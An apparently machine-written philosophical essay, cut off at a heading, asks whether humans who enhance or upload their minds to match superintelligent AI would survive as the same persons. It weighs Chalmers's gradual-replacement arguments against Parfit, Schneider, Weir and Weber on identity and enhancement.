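# Would humans who matched superintelligent AI still be human stakeholders?

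## What parity with superintelligent AI means and why it raises the question of replacement

Superintelligent AI is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the most capable humans at almost every kind of thinking. One proposal for living alongside it is for humans to keep up by enhancing their brains, replacing brain tissue with faster hardware, or copying their minds into computers and improving them there. This appeals because people who kept up would have nobody above them. But it is unclear whether people who matched the machines would still be the same people, caring about the same things, or would be somebody else.

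### Four places for humans

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), listed four possible outcomes for humans in a world with AI more intelligent than they are: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration. Under isolation, humans have little or no contact with the machines, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, humans share a world with the machines and interact with them, but rank below them. Under integration, humans become superintelligent themselves.

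Chalmers arrives at integration by rejecting the alternatives, judging each option by what a self-interested human would want. He sees isolation as a cultural and technological isolationism that ignores progress elsewhere. He thinks inferiority may be unworkable, because the machines will almost certainly run enormously faster than human brains, and that it threatens to deprive human lives of significance. He grants that inferiority would be more attractive if the machines valued human happiness above everything else, but he still thinks it would be much better to be their peers.

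The objection about speed is the weaker of the two, because slow creatures can live for a long time among fast ones that leave them enough to live on. Vladimir Nesov, in the essay *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, thinks present AI development will likely lead to something similar, in which machines with even a slight regard for human welfare sustain humanity in comfort on a tiny share of the available resources and keep the rest. The main objection to inferiority is therefore the loss of significance, and a reader who would not miss significance has little reason to want more than inferiority. Nesov also points to a drawback that Chalmers's list leaves out. Individual humans could never grow to the level of the strongest AIs without considerable resources, so a comfortable inferiority might permanently rule out integration.

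Chalmers writes that even if we integrate with AI, to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run, "we will probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely." Other writers dispute this, but the possibility is why keeping up with machines raises the question of whether we would survive the change.

Chalmers also uses a single "we" in his list. People would probably split, with some enhancing themselves and others refusing or lacking the means. The same future could then be integration for the enhanced and inferiority for everyone else.

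### How far ahead the machines would be

How much a person would have to change to match superintelligent AI depends on how far ahead the AI is, and definitions of superintelligence differ widely on this. Chalmers distinguishes three levels. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a public call to prohibit the development of such systems for the time being, requires only that AI can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". A system could meet this definition with a much smaller lead over humans than Chalmers's definition requires.

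How much humans would have to change to catch up depends on which definition of superintelligence is used. Matching a system that only just met the institute's definition might take abilities somewhat beyond those of the best living specialists, while matching Chalmers's AI++ would take a change at least as large as turning a mouse into the cleverest person alive. A change on that scale is usually called radical enhancement, which means raising mental abilities far beyond anything humans have had, as opposed to moderate improvement within or near the human range.

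Parity means that minds that began as human match the most capable AI systems in speed, scope and quality of thought. A mind could have one of these without the others. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a mind that merely runs faster does not count as more intelligent. A human brain copied faithfully onto fast hardware might think a year's thoughts in a day, but they would be the same thoughts the person would have had anyway. Scope is separate from both. Nesov says that AIs have advantages over biological humans regardless of intelligence, including the ability to learn many things in parallel and merge the results into one mind, and the ability to split a mind into any number of copies very easily. A person who matched AIs in those respects would live a very odd life, even if they were no cleverer.

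The machines also keep improving, so someone who reached parity one year might lose it by the next. The improvement would largely stop at technological maturity, the state in which nearly all physically possible capabilities have been developed. In Nesov's account, the remaining constraints are then matter, the speed of light and the expansion of the universe. Parity would then depend largely on how many resources each party holds.

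In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within three decades. In November 2026 Croxton, in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts who say that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Later that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the chief executive and president of OpenAI, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Their proposal addresses the gap by restraining AI rather than enhancing people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that the two executives did not say where the first limit should be set. If growth in human ability does loosen the limits, enhancement alone may never close the gap, because each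 gain in human ability could allow a further gain in AI capability.

### The routes

Four routes to parity come up again and again.

- Biological enhancement changes the living brain with drugs, genetic alterations or other biotechnology, and leaves it a living brain.
- Brain implants add electronic parts to it; the philosophers Cody Turner and Susan Schneider, in *Could You Merge With AI?* (2020), give the example of a laboratory at the University of Southern California that was developing an artificial hippocampus to help people with severe memory impairment form new memories.
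- Gradual uploading replaces the brain part by part with artificial components until none of the original tissue remains, for instance by means of tiny devices that each learn to imitate one neuron and then take its place.
- Scanning followed by enhancement records the structure of a whole brain, perhaps by freezing it and analysing it layer by layer, then runs the record as a computer model and improves the model.

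Both uploading routes change what a person is made of and, at some point, what they can do. A perfect upload is by design no more intelligent than the original brain, so any enhancement that brings it to parity must happen during or after the upload. Someone might accept replacing their neurons with silicon but object to then thinking in ways their old brain never could. Others would accept almost any gain in ability as long as their brain stayed alive.

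### What "still human" can mean

To ask whether a mind at parity is still human is to ask at least four things.

It may be a biological question of whether this is the same organism, or at least a member of the same species. For some philosophers, that settles what we are. Animalism, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2014) describes it, is the view that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens* and lasts exactly as long as an animal of that kind does. A mind that has left its body and brain behind fails this test.

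The question of replacement may be about whether the person who existed before the change is the same person afterward or has ceased to exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century answer in psychological terms. On their view, a future being is you if it inherits your memories, beliefs, preferences and so on in the right way, though they disagree about what the right way is.

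Or the question may be whether the mind at parity still has the values it used to have. In everyday speech, people confuse this with the question of survival. In the encyclopedia's example, a woman called Baffles loses much of her memory or changes dramatically in character, and people ask whether she is still the same person. They are asking what sort of person she has become. Whether she still exists is a separate question, and they assume that she does.

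Finally, the question may be about claims, such as whether this mind keeps the house, the vote, and the say in the future that belonged to the human it began as. That depends partly on what other people recognise, and law or custom could settle it either way even if philosophers still disagreed.

In ordinary life all four questions have the same answer, which is why the word "human" seldom causes trouble. With enhancement, the answers could differ. Suppose a woman has an implant that greatly improves her reasoning. She keeps every memory but no longer cares whether her children are well. She is the same organism. By the usual psychological tests she is very probably the same person, since nearly everything in her mind has carried over. Her bank and her government would see no reason to treat her as someone new. But she has lost her values, or at least the ones her family would have named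 first.

In a case from Chalmers, Dave's brain is scanned without harm, and a computer starts running the copy. Chalmers calls the original BioDave and the copy DigiDave. DigiDave remembers Dave's life and, at the start, loves the people Dave loved, but he is not the same organism as Dave. Chalmers finds it natural to say that DigiDave has some rights, but that Dave's possessions and friends belong with BioDave. Unlike the woman with the implant, who keeps her claims but loses her values, DigiDave keeps Dave's values and has, at best, a contested title to Dave's claims.

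*Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) argues that biological and social continuities sustain the identity of human agents over time, whereas a system that can edit its own self-models and evaluators alters the machinery that would mark its later states as continuations of its earlier ones. The argument is about machines, but it seems to apply equally to a person who can edit their own mind. An implant that removed the woman's love for her children could also remove her sense that anything was missing. If it did, she would say she was still herself, but her answer would be little evidence that she was.

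### The dilemma

These distinctions matter for more than personal survival, because humans currently have a standing in the world that does not depend on their intelligence. A human stakeholder is a party with a recognised claim to a say and a share in the future because it is, or represents, humanity. Replacement is an outcome in which the parties that match superintelligent AI are new beings, and the original humans, or what they cared about, are gone. This could happen without violence, for example through a long series of purchases that each customer was glad to have made.

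*AI as IA* (2025), a survey of ways to use AI to augment human intellect, forecasts that as narrow forms of superintelligent AI appear, people risk becoming obsolete at work and even in activities such as moral deliberation, and that this will probably strengthen the case for a genuine fusion of human and machine. Some of the people who build AI have also argued for merging with it. Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink aims to connect brains directly to computers, has recommended merging biological and machine intelligence so that humans don't become outmoded. Sam Altman argued in a 2017 blog post that merging with the machines would be humanity's best chance of surviving superintelligence. The Nation (2026) recalled that post when Altman wrote in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools for people, "not entities to replace them".

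But humans who change enough to match superintelligent AI may not survive to benefit from the change. Turner and Schneider imagine a clinic in 2045 that sells a package called Merge, which over five years augments all of a customer's mental functions and moves them to the cloud. They ask why anyone would buy it if the customer would cease to exist along the way and someone else would take over. In their view, knowingly giving up a property without which one would not exist is tantamount to suicide, however splendid the resulting being. Schneider wrote in Nautilus that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you", and that people who enhance themselves may end their lives without knowing it.

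The dangers of becoming irrelevant and of ceasing to exist both grow as the machines get further ahead. If the machines are only a little ahead, moderate improvement might be enough to match them, and few people would think that it killed anyone. If they are as far ahead as Chalmers's comparison with the mouse implies, people who stay as they are seem to have no hope of keeping any influence, and people who try to catch up seem least likely to survive the change. The dilemma also mixes two kinds of loss, because irrelevance threatens humanity as a party, while ceasing to exist threatens particular people. A family, for example, goes on after the parents die, and most parents do not regard their children as replacements in any sinister sense.

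Writers have taken three positions on this problem. Chalmers tentatively thinks that a person can survive a complete change of material and mental architecture if it happens gradually enough. Turner and Schneider warn that radical enhancement may replace the person with someone else, and they provisionally advise choosing biological enhancements over invasive ones that replace parts of the brain. Nesov defines the future of humanity as whatever grows out of modern human civilisation, even if no biological humans remain. On this view, a sufficiently alien AI belongs to that future only if those within it would, on reflection, endorse the AI as a good part of their future.

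## The view that gradual change keeps the same person

A seventy-year-old has few of the cells and memories they had at five, yet hardly anyone concludes that the child died along the way. Some philosophers extend this reasoning to technology. They think a person would survive their brain turning into something else if the change were slow enough and each stage grew out of the one before. The case is strong if only the brain's material changes, but weaker if the way the mind works changes too, as it probably would on most routes to parity with superintelligent AI.

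### Replacing Dave's brain

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a procedure that replaces 1% of Dave's brain with a silicon circuit every month for 100 months, until no brain tissue remains. Each circuit gives the same outputs for the same inputs as the tissue it replaces. At every stage, then, Dave has a functional isomorph of his old brain, meaning a system whose parts do exactly what the original parts did, in another material. If Dave-n is the system after n months, the argument runs:

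1. For every n below 100, Dave-(n+1) is the same person as Dave-n.
2. If that is true at every step, then Dave-100 is the same person as Dave.
3. Therefore Dave-100 is Dave.

Premise 2 relies only on the rule that if a is b, and b is c, then a is c, so the argument depends mainly on premise 1. Chalmers defends premise 1 by arguing that anyone who denies it must believe that replacing a particular 1% of Dave's brain during the 100 months would end his life. But the procedure could replace that 1% in smaller pieces, and the same question would arise for each piece, until the critic had to say that replacing a single neuron can end a person's life.

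Dave also has to stay conscious, since a Dave-100 with no inner life would hardly count as a survivor. Chalmers assumes that a computer could reproduce whatever neurons do, and considers what could happen to Dave's consciousness as circuits replace his neurons. It might vanish at one replacement, but this raises the earlier problem about single neurons again. It might fade, so that at some stage Dave hears nothing, or sees only in black and white, while he talks and acts exactly as before and believes that nothing has changed. Chalmers finds it implausible that a conscious being could be so wrong about its own experience, and he concludes that consciousness most plausibly stays throughout.

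People who think that consciousness needs living tissue can resist this argument, because the circuits guarantee that Dave will say the same things whether or not his experience is fading. *Mind Uploading from the Perspective of Mortal Computation* (2026) criticizes optimists for leaving the consciousness of uploads unexamined. That criticism is unfair to Chalmers, but the rest of his case does depend on uploads being conscious.

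### Heaps, neurons and Lego

Premises of this kind can lead to false conclusions. If you take one grain from a heap of sand, you still have a heap, but repeating that step seems to prove that a single grain is a heap. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, after the Greek word for a heap. A critic can therefore accept that no single month kills Dave and still deny that Dave-100 is Dave. There may be stages at which it is neither true nor false that he is still Dave. Or survival may come in degrees, so that each Dave survives almost completely in the next one and less completely in later ones, and the procedure slowly kills the original.

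Chalmers replies that it is unclear why we should describe Dave as slowly dying rather than as existing throughout. He adds that the matter in everyone's brain is gradually replaced over the years. If gradual replacement kills people, then this ordinary process does too.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that replacement as such is fatal, but a weaker one to someone who objects to silicon in particular. Ordinary turnover replaces material with more of the same kind, and in the brain it mostly renews the matter inside neurons, not the neurons themselves. In *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism*, Weir (2024) says he thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, since otherwise fairly common head injuries might be killing people unnoticed. It does not follow that he could survive with a brain made entirely of Lego. Weir recognizes that silicon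 circuits, unlike Lego, would do the work of the missing tissue. But he thinks that anyone who appeals to this difference has assumed what Chalmers set out to prove, that preserving function preserves the person.

Weir is right that surviving the first step doesn't guarantee surviving the ninetieth. But the two patients differ in a way that matters on most theories. The Lego patient loses memories and abilities with each brick, and this loss seems to be what eventually kills him. Dave loses neither. Anyone who thinks Dave dies has to name something else he loses, such as his living tissue or his soul. Animalists and people who believe in souls can do this, but someone who thinks a person's survival depends on their psychology will find it much harder.

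Chalmers has another argument that doesn't rely on the percentages. Suppose Dave is awake the whole time. Replacing a few neurons will not interrupt his consciousness from one moment to the next, so he has a single stream of consciousness from beginning to end. Chalmers argues that the original person survives if there is a single stream.

Corabi and Schneider (2012) argue in *Metaphysics of Uploading*, and Weir agrees, that the word "continuous" is ambiguous. It may mean only that there is conscious experience at every moment, in which case the early experience could belong to Dave and the later experience to somebody new. Or it may mean something strong enough to guarantee that one person has all the experience, but then nobody is entitled to assume that the circuits preserve it. This reasoning seems right, but it applies equally to ordinary life, since nothing in a person's experience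 rules out that a new subject has taken over. Most people don't worry about that, and the objection gives them no special reason to worry about silicon.

Chalmers also predicts that once people have friends and relatives who went through gradual uploading, nearly everyone will come to regard it as survival. He is probably right, but Corabi and Schneider point out that friends and relatives would be just as convinced by a replica they could not tell from the original.

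### From a hundred months to an instant

If Dave survives a procedure that lasts 100 months, it is hard to see why he would not survive one that replaces each neuron in turn over a few hours, or even minutes or seconds. At the limit, the procedure replaces the whole brain at once, which amounts to destroying it and starting up a copy. Chalmers argues from this that instant uploading is also survivable, since there seems to be no difference in principle between taking seconds and doing it instantly.

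He also argues for the opposite conclusion, from the case of the harmless scan that leaves both BioDave and his computer copy, DigiDave:

1. When the original brain survives the scan, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the original brain survives, then he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The first premise is very natural, because BioDave is sitting there and seems to be Dave. The second rests on the idea that you cannot turn one person into another by killing a third party. Dave would be in the position of a man with an exact twin. If somebody shoots the man and spares the twin, the man is dead, even though the twin has the same kinds of thoughts and feelings.

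An optimist about uploading can reject the second premise by adopting a closest-continuer theory, on which a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to them. Dave is then BioDave if BioDave still exists, and DigiDave otherwise. But this makes Dave's survival depend on what happens to someone else. An example in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) makes this look very strange. A machine on Earth destroys Parfit's body and beams its blueprint to Mars, where another machine builds a replica. Suppose the replica is Parfit, because he has no rival. Scientists on Io, a moon of Jupiter, then use the same blueprint to build a second replica. With two equal candidates, neither can be Parfit, so the man on Mars stops being Parfit at that moment, though nobody on Mars notices a change.

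The optimist can also treat the case as fission, in which one person divides into two and in some sense survives as both. Survival may not require identity, so the optimist can avoid the awkward claim that Dave is identical to both BioDave and DigiDave, who soon have different thoughts and are plainly two people. Chalmers considers this the optimist's best reply, and Weber's *The multiplicity objection against uploading optimism* (2025) likewise concludes that the prospect of several uploads does not defeat the hope of surviving as one. Chalmers thinks the pessimist should answer the speeding-up argument by saying that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time seems to be the same ship at the end, unlike a duplicate built from scratch. He warns against relying too heavily on this analogy, since what we call a ship may be a matter of convention, and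 our own survival seems to be more than that.

He ends up unsure about instant uploading and would hesitate before undergoing it. About gradual uploading he is reasonably confident.

### Whether the pace makes a difference

Corabi and Schneider think this confidence is misplaced, because gradual uploading faces the same problems as instant uploading. They argue that instant uploading can make a person jump from a brain in Australia to a computer in the United States without passing through any place in between, and that objects do not move that way. They believe gradual uploading also involves a jump, at the moment when the computer assembles the data and the new system comes into being.

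But Chalmers's procedure has no such moment, because each new component works alongside the remaining neurons from the start and the person moves, if at all, one neuron at a time. He also replies that some things do jump, since a university can move from one town to another by decree. The objection is therefore weak against Dave's hundred-month replacement, though it would be stronger against a procedure that stored the scans of his neurons and switched them on together at the end.

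Keith Wiley and Randal Koene also argue that either both gradual and instantaneous uploading preserve the person or neither does, but they believe that both do. They ask us to imagine replacing 1,000 neurons a second, which would take about 1,000 days for a whole brain, and then raising the rate until every neuron is replaced at once. If the person survived slow replacement but not fast replacement, there would have to be either a sharp cut-off at some arbitrary speed or a range of speeds at which the person partly survived. They find both implausible.

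The philosopher Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* (2025), defends the ordinary opinion that pace matters. A tree that replaces its cells over the years is the same tree, but destroying and replacing all its cells in an instant would produce a new one. Weber thinks that speed is only a sign of what matters, which is that an object's earlier states cause its own later states. He calls this immanent causation. A chair is in the room this afternoon largely because it was there this morning. If one of Michelangelo's statues crumbled to dust and someone put all the dust back as it was, the result would be a replica, because its shape would be due to the restorer's work and not to the statue's earlier states.

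Weber applies this to replacement with a simple model. An object has 100 parts that contribute equally to its next state, and a new part counts as old once it has been in place for three units of time. If one part is replaced per unit of time, then after ten units 97 parts are old and three are new, so old parts contribute 97% of the object's next state. The figure falls to 85% at five parts per unit, 70% at ten, and zero if all the parts are replaced at once. On this account, gradual uploading leaves Dave with one brain that slowly turns to silicon, while instant uploading destroys his brain and supplies another. Weber adds the premise that people survive only as long as the physical system supporting their mind persists. It follows that Dave can survive gradual uploading but not instant uploading.

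Many psychological theorists would reject that last premise, because they think it does not matter what carries a person's memories and character forward. The model also leaves open how long a silicon neuron takes to become an old part of the brain, since Weber's three units are only an illustration. Neurons work quickly, so if a new part belongs to the brain as soon as it has done a little work there, an upload lasting minutes might be as safe as one lasting years. Weber admits that his view leads either to a sharp cut-off or to borderline cases, the two results that Wiley and Koene wanted to avoid. He thinks we already have to accept this for trees and ships, and he suggests that there is a threshold above which a person survives completely. That seems reasonable. Someone choosing between procedures does not need to settle the dispute, since nobody in it thinks that going slowly makes things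 worse.

### Links between a mind and its past

Dave keeps his whole psychology, so the replacement argument doesn't depend on how much of it he must keep to remain the same person. Parfit tries to specify how much is needed, starting from direct links between a person at two times: remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier intention, or still having a certain belief, desire or trait. Psychological connectedness consists of such links and comes in degrees, from just one link to thousands. It is strong if a person keeps, from one day to the next, at least half as many links as almost everybody keeps in ordinary life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

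Parfit needs both ideas because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. He is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and the man he was yesterday was strongly connected to the man he was the day before. But he is not strongly connected to himself twenty years ago, since he remembers very little of any particular day from that time. Identity therefore cannot consist in strong connectedness. Continuity is transitive, so a psychological theorist can say that a later person is you if they are psychologically continuous with you, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and nobody else is continuous with you in the same way.

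The difference hardly matters over an ordinary lifespan, but it could matter a great deal over many upgrades. Suppose that each upgrade keeps 95% of the remaining direct links to the original person. After n upgrades, the share left is 0.95ⁿ, which is about 49% after 14 upgrades and 0.6% after 100. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

| Links kept at each upgrade | Left after 14 upgrades | Left after 100 upgrades |
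|---|---|---|
| 99% | 87% | 37% |
| 95% | 49% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.006% | practically none |

Continuity holds in all of these cases, provided that each version of the mind forms new links to the next as the old ones go. Even the bottom row roughly meets Parfit's threshold. A person who kept only half their links from each day to the next could be psychologically continuous all week, yet end it with less than 1% of the original links. For half of the original links to survive 100 upgrades, each upgrade would have to preserve about 99.3% of those remaining.

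The calculation holds only if losses fall evenly across the links, and real losses probably would not. If the designers protected someone's earliest memories and closest attachments from every upgrade, and these made up a fifth of the links, about 20% of the links would remain after 100 upgrades instead of 0.6%. So it matters which links an upgrade puts at risk, as well as how many.

Parfit thinks continuity is not enough if connectedness has gone. He imagines people who reproduce by splitting in two, like amoebae, starting with a woman called Eve. The fiftieth in line, Quinquagesima, is psychologically continuous with Eve but has none of Eve's memories of her life and none of the traits that made Eve different from her neighbours. He also asks readers to suppose that in two days the only experiences they remember will be tomorrow's. Most people would be appalled, even though the chain of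 memory would be intact. Likewise, someone could stop loving everyone they now love without any break in continuity. Parfit concludes that connectedness and continuity both matter, and says he knows of no argument for ranking one above the other.

### What matters in survival

Parfit's most famous argument begins with a range of possible operations called the Combined Spectrum. At the near end, surgeons do nothing to him. In the next case, they replace a few of his cells with slightly different ones, and he wakes up with a few apparent memories of the film star Greta Garbo's life and a new enjoyment of acting. Further along, they replace more cells, and the person who wakes up is less like Parfit and more like Garbo. At the far end, they destroy his brain and body and build a perfect replica of Garbo out of new matter.

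The person at the near end is Parfit, and the person at the far end clearly is not. So either there is a sharp line where a few cells make the difference between life and death, or there are cases in the middle where the question "Will that be me?" has no answer. Parfit finds the sharp line incredible unless people have something like souls, and he sees much evidence against that. He therefore accepts that the question can be empty. Someone who knew exactly which cells the surgeons would replace, and which memories and traits would last, would know everything there was to know. Performing the operations would not answer the question, because the patient's beliefs on waking would not show who the patient was.

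This is hard to accept about oneself, but Parfit thinks it matters less than it seems to, and he explains why with a case of division. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers, and each half works well enough to support his whole mental life. If only one transplant had succeeded, he would have survived. When both succeed, two people wake up with his memories and character. They cannot both be him, since they are two people, and nothing could make it true that just one of them is. The best description is that neither is. Yet Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?", since his relation to each of them contains everything it would have contained if the other had not existed.

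Parfit concludes that what matters in survival is relation R, not identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with any cause. It usually holds between one person now and one person later, and we can then call them the same person. When it holds between one person now and several people later, we can't, but little or nothing worth wanting has been lost. Chalmers recommends that optimists about uploading use this view to answer the BioDave argument. Dave can agree that he is not DigiDave and still regard DigiDave's future as about as good as his own survival.

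Weir thinks that the reply has greater drawbacks than its users realise. People want to become posthuman so that they themselves can escape death and enjoy the world to come. Weir argues that this wish rests on a mistake if Parfit is right, because the only things left to care about are links and chains of links. Many people will not care very much about those if there is no deeper sense in which the future person is them. But if they return to the deeper view of identity, they no longer have any good reason to think that a person would survive being uploaded. Weir adds that anyone who values the links has reason to choose enhancements that change as little as possible.

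Weir's point about motives seems correct. But if Parfit is right, people who refuse to upload don't keep the deeper kind of identity either, because nobody ever had it. Only R relates them today to themselves tomorrow. Someone who accepts that and still makes plans for next year has no obvious reason to treat a gradual upload differently. The advice to change as little as possible is also too simple. Parfit thinks the value of surviving as a later person depends partly on how connected one is to that person and partly on what one thinks of that person's features. In his example, hypnosis cures a man of untidiness, laziness, fear of flying and nicotine addiction, but also erases his memories of a wretched life. The man may reasonably be delighted, even though he loses many psychological connections to his earlier self.

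### From replacement to enhancement

After his hundred months, Dave is no cleverer than he was at the beginning. Each step looked harmless because every part kept the same function, so the whole argument depends on his intelligence staying the same. Matching superintelligent AI would take further changes, each with its own difficulties.

Extra speed looks like the easiest change for this view to allow. Once all of Dave's brain is silicon, running it faster changes none of the relations between its parts. It would only make a problem that very long lives have anyway arrive sooner. Parfit imagines immortal people whose direct links to their own past last about five hundred years, so they are continuous with their distant past selves but otherwise have little to do with them. An upload that lived through a year in a day would live through five hundred years in about sixteen months.

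Matching AI in scope is a stranger case. If it means copying oneself and later merging what the copies have learned, it involves division followed by fusion. Parfit regards division as about as good as ordinary survival. He is more cautious about fusion, because two people who have grown apart may have tastes and aims that cancel out. In his example, a socialist who loves Wagner fuses with a conservative who hates Wagner, and the result is "a tone-deaf floating voter". Copies might lose a lot by merging after a subjective century apart, though they would lose little after an afternoon.

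Quality of thought is the hard part because the mind itself has to work differently. Chalmers treats this as a separate question and answers it in a few lines. He considers enhancement that gives someone a wholly different cognitive architecture, meaning a different basic organisation of memory, reasoning and other faculties. He thinks it is reasonable to hold that the original person survives if the architecture changes one component at a time and each stage has reasonable psychological continuity with the one before.

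Transitivity works here as it did for Dave, but the support for the individual steps is weaker. Growing up is a better comparison here than neural turnover, which leaves the brain working as it did. A five-year-old's mind changes enormously on the way to adulthood, and we still say that the child became the adult. This supports Chalmers, though growing up follows a course that billions of people have taken before, and it stops at an ordinary adult. Each step also has to be small in its effect on the mind, not just physically small. Replacing 1% of a brain with an exact functional match has no effect on the mind, but altering 1% could have a very large effect if that 1% governed what the person wanted. Effects on the mind are also harder to measure. With an exact replacement, engineers could check that the new part's outputs matched the old one's. An enhancement is supposed to change the outputs,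 so engineers could not tell from a mismatch whether they had improved or damaged the person.

The Combined Spectrum shows how much Chalmers's condition would allow. Parfit presents it as a set of alternative operations, each done all at once. But suppose a clinic carried it out as a course of treatment, changing a few cells every month until the patient was an exact replica of Greta Garbo. Each month's patient would be strongly connected to the last month's. By Chalmers's standard, it would be reasonable to say that the original person had survived, as someone with Garbo's memories and none of their own. One could accept that people can survive as anything if they change slowly enough. But survival would then be less of a comfort, and it would make sense to ask, as Parfit does, how many links remained and whether they were the ones the person cared about.

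Unlike the treatment that produces Garbo, which has to remove somebody else, a better memory or a new kind of mathematical insight could in principle leave everything already in the mind intact. Parfit counts the links between the earlier and later person, not the share of the later person's mind they make up. So a vast mind that still had all of Dave's memories, intentions and attachments would be as strongly connected to Dave as he is to himself tomorrow, even if these were only a millionth of what it thought about. Schneider, who warns that too much enhancement ends a person's life, would not accept that this is enough. It is also unclear whether a mind with a wholly different architecture could have Dave's beliefs and attachments at all, or only records of them.

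## The view that radical enhancement replaces the person

Someone who sets out to become superintelligent might not survive the process, or might survive it and lead a life they would never have wanted. The philosopher Bernard Williams separated these dangers in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), an essay about a woman in a Karel Čapek play who has reached the age of 342 by taking an elixir of life. She is bored and cold, and she eventually refuses the elixir and dies. Williams argues that it makes sense for a person to want an endless life only if the one who lives on is clearly that person, and the life fits the aims they have now in wanting to survive at all. Their desires may change along the way, provided they can understand how someone with their character could come to have the new ones.

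Williams concluded that an endless life would eventually become unbearably dull. *Destiny and Desire* (Blackford 2021) collects replies to this claim, including Richard Momeyer's that the world is too varied to exhaust and that some pleasures, such as food and sex, renew themselves. But the two conditions don't depend on the prediction of boredom, and they apply to greater intelligence as well as to longer life. Susan Schneider, partly in work with Cody Turner, argues that radical enhancement may fail the condition about identity, and Nicholas Agar argues that it would probably fail the one about aims.

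### What Merge would have to preserve

A thing's essential properties are those it must have for as long as it exists. A man who loses his hair still exists, so having hair is not essential to him.

Turner and Schneider apply this idea to Merge, their imaginary five-year move to the cloud. They count knowingly giving up an essential property as suicide, because someone else would enjoy the superintelligence. In practice, though, hardly any customer would know they were giving one up. Most would be taking a risk, and its size would depend on what a person essentially is.

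If a person is essentially a living brain and body, Merge is fatal. On this view, thought depends on the brain and can't move to another material, so someone who keeps replacing brain tissue with chips will eventually have too little brain left to survive. In *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, an interview with John Horgan, Schneider calls this "brain drain". If a person is essentially a soul, the customer needs a reason to believe the soul would stay with the altered brain, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could show that.

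Under psychological theories, the customer is more likely to remain the same person, since chips could perhaps carry memories and character as well as neurons do. Turner and Schneider warn that radical changes to memory or personality might still break the continuity these theories require. That warning is fair for sudden changes, but Merge takes five years, which may be slow enough to preserve continuity in Parfit's sense even as the direct psychological links to the person who signed the contract dwindle.

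Some psychological theorists, including Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd, think that psychological links are not enough, and that a person must also have a story that joins up the events of their life. Turner and Schneider ask what happens if a device joins up the events, as a lifelog can. A lifelog is a camera worn round the neck, whose pictures are used to make an illustrated account of the wearer's days. That account might replace the wearer's own story, or the device might just help them to tell it, as a diary does. A cloud service that did most of a customer's remembering would raise the same doubt on a much larger scale, even if it never lost a memory.

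Finally, there may be no self at all, only a bundle of impressions, as David Hume thought. On this view nobody survives Merge, but nobody survives from one day to the next in ordinary life either. The customer can decide on other grounds, such as whether the result would be happy, or whether the universe would be better with more superintelligence in it. Coseru (2024), in *Artificial Minds and the Dilemma of Personal Identity*, doubts that enhancers can rely on the Buddhist version of the view. In the Mahāyāna tradition the mind is ungraspable and doesn't withstand analysis, so there is no definite pattern in the brain for engineers to copy and improve. This is a good reply to anyone who cites the Buddha in support of uploading, but it has less force against a follower of Hume, who can reject the self and still accept neuroscience.

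So none of these theories implies that a person is certain to survive radical enhancement. The psychological theories come closest, but even on those, survival depends on how engineers carry out the enhancement.

### Whether a mind is a program

People who favor merging with machines usually hold a psychological theory that Schneider calls patternism in her Nautilus article *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019). On this theory, you are the algorithm your brain runs, and you can survive in anything else that runs it. Schneider tests it against Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*, whose hero, Jake Sullivan, has an inoperable brain tumor. He pays a company to copy his mind into an android, but he gets up from the scanner still ill. He is in the same position as BioDave, and Schneider concludes that having the right pattern can't be enough to make someone Jake.

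Schneider considers adding a requirement that a person follow a continuous path through space and time. Unlike the android, the man who leaves the laboratory has followed such a path since birth. But a patternist who accepts this requirement can no longer regard scanning as a way to survive, which is how the company in Sawyer's novel sells it.

Merging is harder to rule out this way because, like Dave's hundred-month replacement, it need not break the path. According to Coseru, Schneider thinks gradual replacement still faces a problem about what the new parts are made of. That is a reason for caution if the brain-based theory might be true, but a convinced patternist already believes the material is irrelevant.

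Turner and Schneider also argue that a mind is not a program. A program is a list of instructions and, like an equation, has no location and does nothing by itself. Minds are in particular places, their thoughts cause actions, and time passes for them. The obvious reply is that a mind is a running program, which is a physical event with causes and effects. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's review of Schneider's 2019 book *Artificial You*, she considers this an improvement but thinks it amounts to patternism with the continuous path added, and so has the same problem with uploading.

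She seems to be right about scanning. Two performances of a symphony are two events, even if they match exactly, and if I am one performance, starting another elsewhere does not preserve me. But an orchestra can replace its players one at a time during a single performance, so the objection has little force against gradual uploading.

Coseru objects more generally that persons are processes rather than things, and that engineers cannot enhance a process by swapping its parts as they could with a machine. An organism lasts by continually rebuilding itself out of matter and energy from its surroundings, which microchips don't do. This objection looks too strong. People live for decades with artificial heart valves, so a living process can evidently take in some parts that never rebuild themselves. The objection has more force against replacing the whole brain, because no living process would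 remain to take in the new parts. Even then, Coseru holds that what persists in an organism is its form of organization, not its matter, and he grants that this sounds rather like patternism.

### Advice for people who don't know what they are

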